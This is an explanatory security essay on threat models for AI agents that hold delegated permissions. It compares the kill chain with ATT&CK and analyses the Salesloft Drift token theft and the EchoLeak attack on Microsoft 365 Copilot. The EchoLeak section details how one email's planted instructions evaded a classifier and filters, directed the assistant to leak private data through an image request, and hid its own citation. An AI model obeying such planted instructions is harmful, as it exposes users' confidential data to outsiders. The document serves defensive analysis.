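# Threat modelling for AI agents that hold legitimate delegated permissions

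## Staged attack models, and agents that already hold access

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions as well as write text. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, file stores, code repositories and payment systems, and authorise them to act there for a person or the company. Security specialists call this authority delegated permission.

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Defenders often start from a staged attack model, which describes an intrusion as a series of steps and helps them decide where to detect or block it. The best known is the cyber kill chain, which the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Many defenders use it alongside ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Both grew out of intrusions in which the attacker started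 outside the system. An agent with delegated permissions is already inside, so anyone who gains control of it may be able to skip some of the steps in these models. How much they can skip depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how they gain control of it.

### The 2011 kill chain

The phrase "kill chain" comes from American military doctrine, which lists six steps for attacking a target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. In 2011 three Lockheed Martin analysts applied the idea to the people who were attacking their own company's network. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, were concerned with "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-funded groups that run espionage campaigns over several years. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

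1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks targets and learns about them, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packs a remote-access program and code that exploits a software flaw into something a victim will open, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw it arrive by email attachment, website or USB stick.
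4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a flaw in an application or operating system, though sometimes the attacker simply fools the user.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, which gives the attacker persistence, a foothold that outlasts the first contact.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
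7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do. Usually that means copying data out, but it can also mean damaging systems or using the machine to reach others, which is called lateral movement.

Hutchins and colleagues' central argument is that the defender has the advantage, because an attacker must succeed at all seven stages and can be stopped at any one of them. The common assumption had been that an attacker needs only one hole, so defenders must close them all.

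In their case study, the response team caught an email on 3 March 2009 about an aeronautics conference, sent to five employees with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. A second email came the next day with the same exploit and the same backdoor. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated because it had a new sender, new recipients and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". It carried a PowerPoint file with an exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had seen before. But the attackers had reused their backdoor, their encryption method and an internet address from the second attempt. The team recognised those and blocked the intrusion, seven weeks before Microsoft issued a patch.

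The paper also lists defences for each stage, and those for the last stage matter a good deal for agents. Against exploitation, it lists intrusion detection on the machine, patches and a memory protection called data execution prevention. Against actions on objectives, which is stage seven, it lists audit logs, limits on network traffic and decoy systems, none of which blocks the attacker outright. Hutchins and colleagues did not need much there, because they advised defenders to catch intruders earlier. That advice was sensible when every intruder had to pass through the earlier stages, but it helps much less against someone who can start at or near stage seven.

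### ATT&CK, and attackers who simply log in

ATT&CK instead began with the attacker already inside. MITRE's researchers were running exercises on a live part of their own network to study how to spot an attacker after a break-in, which they took for granted under an "assume breach" rule. They needed a common list of what attackers do. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services in the October 2026 version, including some new techniques that concern AI. A study guide, Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists AI prompt injection as one of the additions.

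A tactic is a goal, such as getting hold of credentials. A technique is a way of reaching it, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory. One technique can serve several tactics. The important difference from the kill chain is order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the two models as complementary and says that the kill chain has ordered phases, while ATT&CK's tactics have no order and may not all appear in a single intrusion. An attack with no break-in therefore fits into ATT&CK as a record with fewer entries. ATT&CK offers no equivalent of the 2011 argument, though, because an unordered catalogue does not imply that blocking one technique stops the attacker.

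ATT&CK has also covered attackers with legitimate access for years. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) describes how attackers use existing credentials to get in, stay in, gain higher privileges or avoid notice, and notes that they may choose not to use malware. Its cases include Carbanak, a criminal group that used bank employees' credentials to send itself millions of dollars. A more specific entry, MITRE's *Valid Accounts: Domain Accounts*, covers accounts used by services as well as those of users and administrators.

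A second entry, MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018), comes closer still to delegated permission. It covers attackers who compromise a supplier or partner and then use the access the victim gave that company. In one example, the group HAFNIUM stole keys from cloud companies and used them to enter their customers' systems.

Defenders already knew that such attackers are hard to spot. Strom and colleagues wrote that the use of a valid account would rarely justify an alert by itself, because people use valid accounts all day. Staged models had also been applied to attackers who already had access. Hutchins and colleagues cited two 2009 papers that divided the actions of malicious insiders into phases and matched defences to each.

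So starting an attack with legitimate access is not new, but agents give outsiders another way to obtain that access. A thief needs the credential, and an insider has to be willing to misuse their access. An agent may carry out an outsider's wishes because of a paragraph of text, without the outsider ever taking its credential.

### How an agent comes to hold authority

An administrator can give an agent its own service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. Logs then record the agent under its own name, which makes its actions fairly easy to trace. But an agent that serves many people tends to need the permissions of all of them, so a junior employee may be asking questions of an agent that can read the whole customer database.

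Alternatively, a user lends the agent their own authority. The user clicks "allow" on a consent screen, and the agent receives an access token, a digital credential that lets software act on an account without the password. Each token has a scope, the list of operations and data it covers. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so the agent often also gets a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones without asking the user again. Here the agent can do no more than the user could, but the logs may show only that the user's account opened a file, so it can be hard to tell whether the person or the agent opened it.

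The crudest arrangement is a credential shared by several programs, such as a key in a configuration file. An investigator cannot easily tell which program made a given request, and replacing the key interrupts all of them.

Many agents use several kinds of credentials. One might use a service account for the customer database, an employee's token for email and a shared key for the code repository. An attacker cares about the agent's reach, which is everything they could read, change or send by controlling it. Read access to confidential files and permission to send email may each look harmless to the person who approved it, but together they allow the agent to send those files to a stranger.

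### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Programs misused their authority on behalf of others long before language models existed. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, from 1988, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, recorded statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the billing records were lost.

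The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Adding a check on the directory name would have broken legitimate uses, and checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files open. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and the compiler would use the matching one for each write.

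An agent is a deputy in the same sense. It acts with the authority of its owner or user, but it also reads text from people who lack that authority. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds a hidden line to their CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

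Web developers tend to find this familiar because SQL injection works in a similar way. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a carelessly built website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to execute it. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

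David C now considers that comparison dangerous because it suggests that a fix like the one for databases is available. With a parameterised query, the developer supplies the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to prioritise certain instructions, mark which passages are data, or filter suspicious text. These measures make an attack harder, but none guarantees that the model will treat the CV only as data.

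He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy could repair his compiler by making it specify which authority it was using. The NCSC thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever repair a model in that way, so designers should work on reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. For any tool the model can call, they should plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to that tool could do.

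This argument, based on how the models work, is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to stop prompt injection. But it doesn't show how often an injection succeeds against a particular agent, and that rate matters for a threat model.

### The claim that agents make the kill chain obsolete

In March 2026 The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, ran an article arguing that AI agents make the kill chain obsolete. A note at the end labels it a contributed piece from a partner. The partner, Reco, sells software for finding and monitoring agents, and about half of the text describes its product. Reco benefits if readers accept the conclusion, but the reasoning can be judged separately from that interest.

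Reco describes a kill chain of six stages: initial access (the first foothold), persistence, reconnaissance, lateral movement, privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) and exfiltration (getting data out). These are closer to a selection of ATT&CK tactics than to Lockheed Martin's seven stages, and most of them come after entry. Each stage gives the defender a chance to detect the attack, but Reco argues that a compromised agent lets an attacker skip all six. The agent's activity history shows what data exists and where. Its connections already run between applications such as Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive, so the attacker doesn't need to move laterally. Administrators often gave it broad permissions on the day they installed it. Because the agent's job is to move data around, theft looks like ordinary work to security tools that search for abnormal behaviour.

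This is largely right about the middle stages. Reconnaissance, lateral movement and privilege escalation are ways to gain knowledge and access that a well-connected agent has from the start. Reco is also right that connections between systems can add up to permissions that no single application's owner would have approved.

The argument is much weaker at the two ends. It begins with an agent that somebody has already compromised and gives little detail on how they did it. The main example in The Hacker News is the agent software OpenClaw, where roughly 12% of the add-ons in a public marketplace were malicious and a flaw let attackers run their own code after a single click. In the 2011 model, the malicious add-on is delivery and the one-click flaw is exploitation. The article's other case is a 2025 espionage campaign involving an AI coding agent that the attackers operated. MITRE lists that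 campaign under valid accounts because the attackers logged in with credentials they had harvested. The campaign is evidence that AI speeds up intrusions, but it has little bearing on what happens when someone hijacks the victim's own agent.

Defenders may also be able to detect prompt injection. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their instructions over several tries, and that failed tool calls could reveal the attack early.

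In the last stage of an attack, the attacker still has to achieve their goal. Suppose an agent copies customer records into the company's own Slack every night. A thief who cannot read that Slack needs the records to go somewhere new, or needs access to one of the usual destinations. Reco seems to accept that such differences are visible, since it advertises a product that separates "normal automation from suspicious deviations" in agents, which could not work if a hijacked agent looked normal in every respect.

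### What a shorter chain costs the defender

Simple arithmetic shows why the claim still appeals to people. Suppose a defender detects each stage with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker who needs n stages then goes undetected with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3, a seven-stage attack goes undetected about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). A two-stage attack, such as planting an instruction and having the agent carry it out, goes undetected 49% of the time (0.7²), about six times as often, even though the defender has the same staff and tools. To get back to 8%, the defender would have to detect each of the two stages about 71% of the time.

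The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that detections at different stages are independent. Real detections tend to fail together, because the same attacker is careful throughout or the same log is missing throughout. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all attackers know how to avoid the defender's sensors entirely, and the defender detects the other half with probability 0.6 at each stage. The average detection rate per stage is still 0.3, but 50% of attackers pass seven stages unseen, against 58% for two. In this case the long chain offers little protection to begin with, and losing five stages changes little.

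Other departures from the simple model make agents look worse. Some stages of an attack are easier to detect than others, and agents tend to remove the easier ones. If the defender still has a 30% chance of noticing the planted instruction but only a 5% chance of noticing an authorised agent taking an authorised action, the attacker gets through about two times in three. Shorter attacks also leave less time to respond. An alarm at the second of seven stages leaves five in which to act, whereas an alarm at the second of two may come after the data has gone.

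Repeated attempts are also not independent, because the defender learns from the first failures what to look for, as happened at Lockheed Martin in 2009. If they were independent, eight tries at 8% each would give an attacker roughly even odds of getting through unseen at least once. An attacker who expects to succeed within a try or two reveals much less to the defender.

### Four ways to act through an agent

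How short the chain really is depends on how the attacker gets the agent's authority. (Agents also sometimes misuse their permissions with no attacker involved, which is a different problem and calls for different models.)

One way is to steal the agent's credential. The attacker copies a token or key and uses it directly, so the language model plays no part and may not be running. Someone must first steal the credential, often through a fairly conventional intrusion, and the theft may happen at a supplier, where the victim cannot see it. Because the attacker connects from their own machines, the defender may notice an unfamiliar address, and the unusual logons that MITRE recommends watching for are still a useful signal.

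An attacker who plants instructions in what the agent reads doesn't need to steal its credential. The agent carries out the attack from its usual location and under its usual identity, so there is no unusual logon to detect. The attack still has a delivery stage, because the text has to reach the agent. It also has an exploitation stage, but this requires only that the model follow the instruction, not that the software have a flaw. The attacker has less control than someone who has stolen a token, and may have to guess which tools the agent has.

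An attacker can also take over the account of someone the agent obeys, for instance by stealing an employee's password or hijacking their chat account, and then ask the agent for what they want. The agent works as intended when it follows instructions from an authorised user's account, so better defences against prompt injection would not help. Most of the old kill chain still applies to the account takeover. The agent shortens the later stages, because it can find and summarise in minutes what an intruder would otherwise have to search for by hand.

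Finally, an attacker can tamper with the agent's tools: the programs it calls, the descriptions that tell it what they do, or the configuration that determines which ones it loads. This requires write access to one of these, or a malicious add-on that somebody installs voluntarily. It gives the attacker persistence, because the altered tool is still there in the next session, when the agent may no longer see a planted email.

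MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques that match three of these routes in ATLAS, its companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems: taking credentials from an agent's configuration, poisoning an agent's context and modifying its configuration. ATT&CK already covered the takeover of an employee's account under valid accounts. Attackers can also combine the routes. For example, a planted instruction might get an agent to send out its access token, after which the attacker no longer needs the agent.

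## Salesloft Drift, 2025: attackers steal an agent's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software, and many companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, without attacking its language model, and used them to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts.

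Google calls the attackers UNC6395, and the internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, calls them GRUB1. The Hacker News reported that Google had found no compelling evidence connecting them to other groups.

### How the attackers reached the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and published Mandiant's findings on the Clari/Salesloft Trust Center. According to Mandiant, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and building code. They downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that GitHub runs).

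Mandiant adds in its closing summary that the attackers used Salesloft's personal access tokens to look around and list secrets. These tokens let a program act on a GitHub account. The attackers took code, as well as secrets held in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. Some of their requests came through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.

The attackers then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), where they found OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. OAuth is the standard behind most "allow" screens. The attackers may have used the secrets from GitHub to get into AWS, but Mandiant doesn't confirm this. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered either system or why it stored the tokens where it did. Mandiant's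 closing summary doesn't explain this either.

The data theft ran from about 8 to 18 August. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, the Google analyst Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. His colleague Austin Larsen said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The true number of thefts is not public. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported that nearly 40 companies had disclosed being caught up in the campaign, including more than 20 that sold security products.

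Besides targeting Salesforce, the attackers used tokens from another Drift product, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this exposed only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not the rest of the company's mail.

### What a stolen token allowed

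The tokens stolen from Drift worked for whoever held them. Unless a customer had set extra restrictions, Salesforce checked that the token was valid but not that Drift was using it. The attackers could therefore connect from their own machines without a password or a second login factor.

The attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, so they could keep their access until someone revoked the tokens. Changing passwords would not have helped. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes the same point about a related campaign, in which callers talked employees into approving a malicious app. Such access bypasses password resets and login monitoring, and can look like activity from a trusted integration.

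The attackers took customer data from the security company Zscaler even though it had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons. They used its Drift token, which Zscaler had left active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it.

With a customer's token, the attackers could do whatever Drift could do in that customer's Salesforce. According to the security vendor SlashID's *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025), Drift could read all accounts, marketing campaigns and sales opportunities, and could read, create and edit all contacts, sales leads and support cases. Drift used this access to create and update leads and contacts and to record chats and meetings. These tasks don't obviously require reading every support case.

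The attackers queried support cases, accounts, users and opportunities, usually counting the records first, and one query requested up to 10,000 cases at once. People who ask for technical help sometimes paste a password or key into the message, and it stays in the case record. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted such credentials. After copying the data, the attackers searched it for passwords, AWS keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data for analysis.

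Drift's permissions limited what the attackers could read in Salesforce, but those credentials could open other systems that Drift had no permission to enter. If an agent can read text in which people leave credentials, an estimate of its reach based only on its list of permissions will therefore be too low.

Cloudflare (2025) searched the cases stolen from it and found 104 API tokens, credentials that its customers' programs used to access Cloudflare's services. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity. As of late August, Mandiant had also not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating. The attackers had prepared for further intrusions, but there is little public evidence that they carried them out.

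### Four and a half days in Cloudflare's Salesforce

Cloudflare reports that at 11:51 UTC on 9 August, the attackers tested a Cloudflare API token that no longer worked. They entered Cloudflare's Salesforce three days later. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer's stolen data.

The attackers logged in to Salesforce at 22:14 on 12 August and requested a list of the kinds of record stored there. The next evening they looked up how support cases were structured and ran a broad query on them. On 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users, looked at how staff handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. Two days later they returned to count the cases.

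On 17 August the attackers switched to a different server and started a bulk export at 11:11:56. The export finished in less than three and a half minutes, and they deleted the job 24 seconds later.

Cloudflare believes the attackers spent the days before the export carefully studying its systems. But several bursts of queries in its timeline lasted less than half a minute, with long gaps between them. This pattern would also fit the theory of David Bradbury, chief security officer at the identity company Okta, that the attackers wrote one large script and ran it against all their targets.

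Either way, this was reconnaissance, which Reco's article describes as a step an attacker could be expected to skip by using the agent's activity history. These attackers had Drift's token but not its history, so they had to find out what data there was. Their queries began more than four days before they took most of the data, so Cloudflare could in principle have noticed them in that time.

### The same attack at the supplier and at a customer

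The seven stages of the 2011 kill chain look very different depending on whose systems they describe.

| Stage | At Salesloft | At Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Attackers search code for secrets after entering GitHub; any earlier research is unknown | One failed token test before entry; the rest comes after login |
| Weaponisation and delivery | Unknown | None |
| Exploitation | Unknown; the attackers are later using Salesloft's GitHub tokens | None; the stolen token is valid |
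| Installation | Attackers add a guest user and set up workflows | None; the token works until someone revokes it |
| Command and control | Attackers send requests through Tor and proxies | Attackers send ordinary requests from rented servers |
| Actions on objectives | Attackers copy code and secrets, then customers' tokens | Attackers export support cases and delete the job |

Most of the kill chain is missing from Cloudflare's column because the attackers had spent about four and a half months, from 22 March to 8 August, on work that only Salesloft could have seen. Customers had no view of Salesloft's GitHub account or Drift's AWS systems, but they could ask questions before buying. Zscaler did, and its chief information security officer, Sam Curry, said that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

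The attackers also had to do this work only once, because a single intrusion produced credentials for all 700 companies. A conventional campaign would have needed a way into each one. Defenders in 2025 still had the advantage that Hutchins and colleagues described, which was several chances to break the chain. However, most of those chances fell to Salesloft, even though most of the data at risk belonged to its customers.

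ATT&CK covers the customer's side of the attack well. SlashID maps the attack to four techniques, none of them specific to AI: stealing application access tokens, using valid accounts, taking data from cloud storage and finding unsecured credentials.

### What gave the attackers away

It is still unclear how anyone first noticed the theft. On 19 or 20 August Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue in Drift, but did not say how. SlashID guesses that Google's security staff may have detected the attempts to read Gmail, which would suggest that many victims could not have detected the theft themselves.

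The attackers left clear signs. Clari/Salesloft told its integration partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of IP addresses, but the attackers' traffic came from Tor and from servers rented at AWS and DigitalOcean. One of their tools sent the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" with its requests. SlashID warns that using a valid token often creates no new login event, but Cloudflare's records included the attackers' logins and the IP addresses they came from.

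Okta had already set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved IP addresses, so the attackers' attempts to use its stolen token failed, as Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recounts. Okta learned of the attempts only when it checked its logs after the public warnings. Blocking a list of known bad addresses would have been less reliable, because much of the traffic came from reputable cloud providers. Bradbury said that few companies restrict addresses in this way because the work is slow and needs help from every supplier. Many online services don't offer the setting.

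He also wants services to bind each token to the program that requested it, using a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The program then has to prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

Most of the other victims learned of the theft after it was over. Salesforce first alerted Zscaler a week after the thefts ended. Cloudflare heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export. The attackers' addresses and software were conspicuous to anyone who checked, but the permissions they used fit Reco's argument that theft through an agent looks like normal work.

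The attackers deleted their export jobs, so the jobs no longer appeared where an administrator would look for them. But Salesforce keeps separate event logs, which recorded the queries, their times and the addresses they came from. Larsen and colleagues found those logs intact, and Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what remained in its own logs.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended the attackers' access, but they had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

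The first response was too narrow. Salesloft said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August, and those tokens remained active. On 28 August, Google confirmed the 9 August theft, revoked the tokens and disabled the integration. It told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The same day, according to the security vendor Nudge Security, Salesforce disabled all its integrations with Salesloft's products.

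Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each connected service.

### How far this is a case about AI

News reports called Drift an AI agent, and Trend Micro, a security company, wrote that the attackers had been "handed keys to a trusted AI agent". The attack depended far more on the stolen access tokens than on the agent. Nobody sent Drift's model a malicious instruction, and the attack would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary web form with the same permissions. The experience of the security company Sophos (2025) supports this. Sophos used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, and said that this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

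From late October 2025, attackers used the same method against Gainsight, another business application. They stole tokens from it and used them to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts, as Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a wider trend of stealing keys and tokens from software suppliers to reach their customers.

The attackers may have used AI themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cloudflare's 2026 threat report describes them using generative AI to navigate companies' systems in real time. Cloudflare's detailed account from September 2025 does not mention this. If the 2026 report is right, AI helped the attackers work faster, but that is not evidence about the risk of giving an agent permissions.

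A better argument for treating this as an AI problem is that companies are connecting many more agents and giving them broad access. There is some evidence for this. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 plugins for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. It found network functions in 1,438 (56%) and functions that use system resources in 1,237 (48%). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the same protocol, gives the example of a Salesforce tool that can retrieve any record when it needs only sales opportunities. It also warns that developers request new permissions when they add features but don't give up old ones when they remove them.

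But these findings do not show that agents are worse than other software. A plugin may well need network access to do its job, and the Salesforce tool is only an illustration. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 ordinary apps from Google's marketplace and found that most also requested more access than their tasks needed. One reason is that Google's permissions are too coarse, so an app that needs a little data has to request a lot. An agent connected through the same permissions would have the same problem.

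A breach at the web hosting company Vercel in April 2026 is stronger evidence that AI tools add new connections of this kind. An employee used a small AI tool called Context.ai. Vercel (2026) says that attackers compromised the tool, took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' stored settings. The tool's Google connection may have exposed hundreds of users at many organisations. Yagub Rahimov, who runs the AI company Polygraf AI, said in IT Brief New Zealand that the employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All". A security team may never learn about a tool that one employee connects in this way, whereas Salesloft's customers knew they had bought Drift.

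## EchoLeak, 2025: one email directs an assistant that can read private files

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let an outsider with no token or password get the model to release private data by sending one email. The attackers in the Drift case, by contrast, used the agent's tokens and ignored its language model. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw. Microsoft fixed it before they published the details, and neither company knows of an attack on a real customer.

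Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office software. Over 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's data (the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats) and gives the language model whatever looks relevant, together with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, and the search may return that email alongside internal data.

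### From the inbox to an outside server

Aim Labs' email contained only text, so antivirus software had nothing to detect. Microsoft used a classifier (a model trained to recognise planted instructions) to try to stop such instructions before they reached Copilot. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioning AI. Ravia (2025) points out in the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, that instructions worded this way are inherently difficult to detect because ordinary work email is full of requests to the recipient.

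The email then did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned it. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on many everyday workplace topics. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for various questions unrelated to the sender.

Once the email was in the model's context (the text it works from when writing an answer), the planted instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted outsider makes the model use data that the outsider has no right to see. He compares it to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges on behalf of a less privileged user, which makes Copilot another of Hardy's confused deputies.

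Copilot could not send email by itself, so to get the data out of the company, Aim Labs had it write a web link with the stolen information in the address. Clicking the link would send that information to the server it pointed to. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed links written in some less common ways.

Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, because a browser fetches images without waiting for a click. Microsoft also had a defence against this, which limited the Copilot page to loading images from a list of sites. The list included several Microsoft services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested it from the outside server, and the data travelled in the request.

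Copilot usually cites its sources, which might have led the employee to the email, but the planted instructions also kept it from citing the email. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

### What the attack skipped and what it still needed

Nobody stole an account or ran malware, and Copilot read only what the employee was permitted to read. Reddy and Gujral describe the result as "full privilege escalation", which is fair because an outsider obtained an insider's data. But no account gained new permissions, and an access check on each file would have shown an authorised employee's assistant opening it.

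According to Ravia, the attacker could take only what the model had in its context, rather than everything the employee could open: the chat history, the files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. One question might expose very little, but the email could stay in the mailbox, and a later question might retrieve it alongside something more valuable.

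EchoLeak lets an attacker skip much of the middle of the kill chain, as Reco argued. The Drift attackers had to list record types and count support cases before they knew what to export, whereas an EchoLeak attacker would not need to know any file names, because the model did the searching and sorting. The attacker would not need to move laterally either, because Copilot's search already covered mail, files and chat.

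The beginning and end of the attack remained, and they took some effort. An attacker had to find a gap in each filter and set up a server to receive the data. Aim Labs found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, so they kept looking until they found the Teams service. The email then had to arrive, get past the classifier and turn up in a search, and the model had to follow its instructions. Getting the data out seems to have been harder than getting the instructions in. Ravia says Aim Labs bypassed the classifier "easily", but describes the hunt for an exit as tedious.

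The installation and command-and-control stages have no real counterpart in this attack. The attacker left no program behind and, after sending the email, could steer Copilot only by sending another.

An attacker could probably do most of the preparation without the victim seeing it. Copilot is a commercial product, so someone with their own subscription could send test emails to their own mailbox until one worked. This weakens David C's hope that failed attempts will reveal attackers, because the failures would happen in the attacker's account. This kind of testing would help an attacker less against an agent that a company had built for itself, because outsiders cannot buy access to it.

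Even after the email was delivered, the victim had few chances to stop the attack. Microsoft ran the classifier, the link filter, the list of image sites and the Teams service, so it had most of the chances to intervene, as Salesloft had. Ravia believes that no setting available to a customer's administrator would have prevented the attack. Fixing the Teams service alone would have forced Aim Labs back to a link that someone had to click or an invitation that someone had to accept.

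Research on attacks against agents often assumes an attacker with this little access. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found 77 papers on threats to agents that specify the attacker's access to the model. In 51.9% of them the attacker could only send queries and read the replies, and in another 27.3% the attacker had no access to the model. The remaining 20.8% assumed more access, such as knowledge of the agent's hidden instructions or a copy of the model's weights. An EchoLeak attacker had no access to the victim's Copilot, although rehearsing on a purchased copy would count as sending queries.

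Shahriar and colleagues caution that these proportions partly reflect which attacks are easiest to study, namely those that need no special access. The figures also count papers, not real intrusions. They still show that a threat model is too optimistic if it assumes an attacker must first learn the agent's internal workings.

### The fix and the flaws that followed

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first repairs to April and the full fix to May, so Copilot stayed exposed for about four months after the report. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It stated that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it (text reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, one repair protected every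 customer at once.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both classified it as an attack over the network that needed no privileges and no action by the user. "No action" slightly overstates how easy the attack is, since the employee does have to use Copilot. "Zero-click" means that the employee need not open the email, click anything or do anything unusual.

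Microsoft's fixes closed particular attack routes. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips outside content of embedded images and the kind of link Aim Labs used, and that it reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Using those options deprives Copilot of some useful information, because many of the emails employees ask about come from outside.

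*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of the same kind in Copilot, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As in EchoLeak, an email got Copilot to fetch private messages and put their contents in a link, but the employee had to click the link, a step that Aim Labs' attack did not need.

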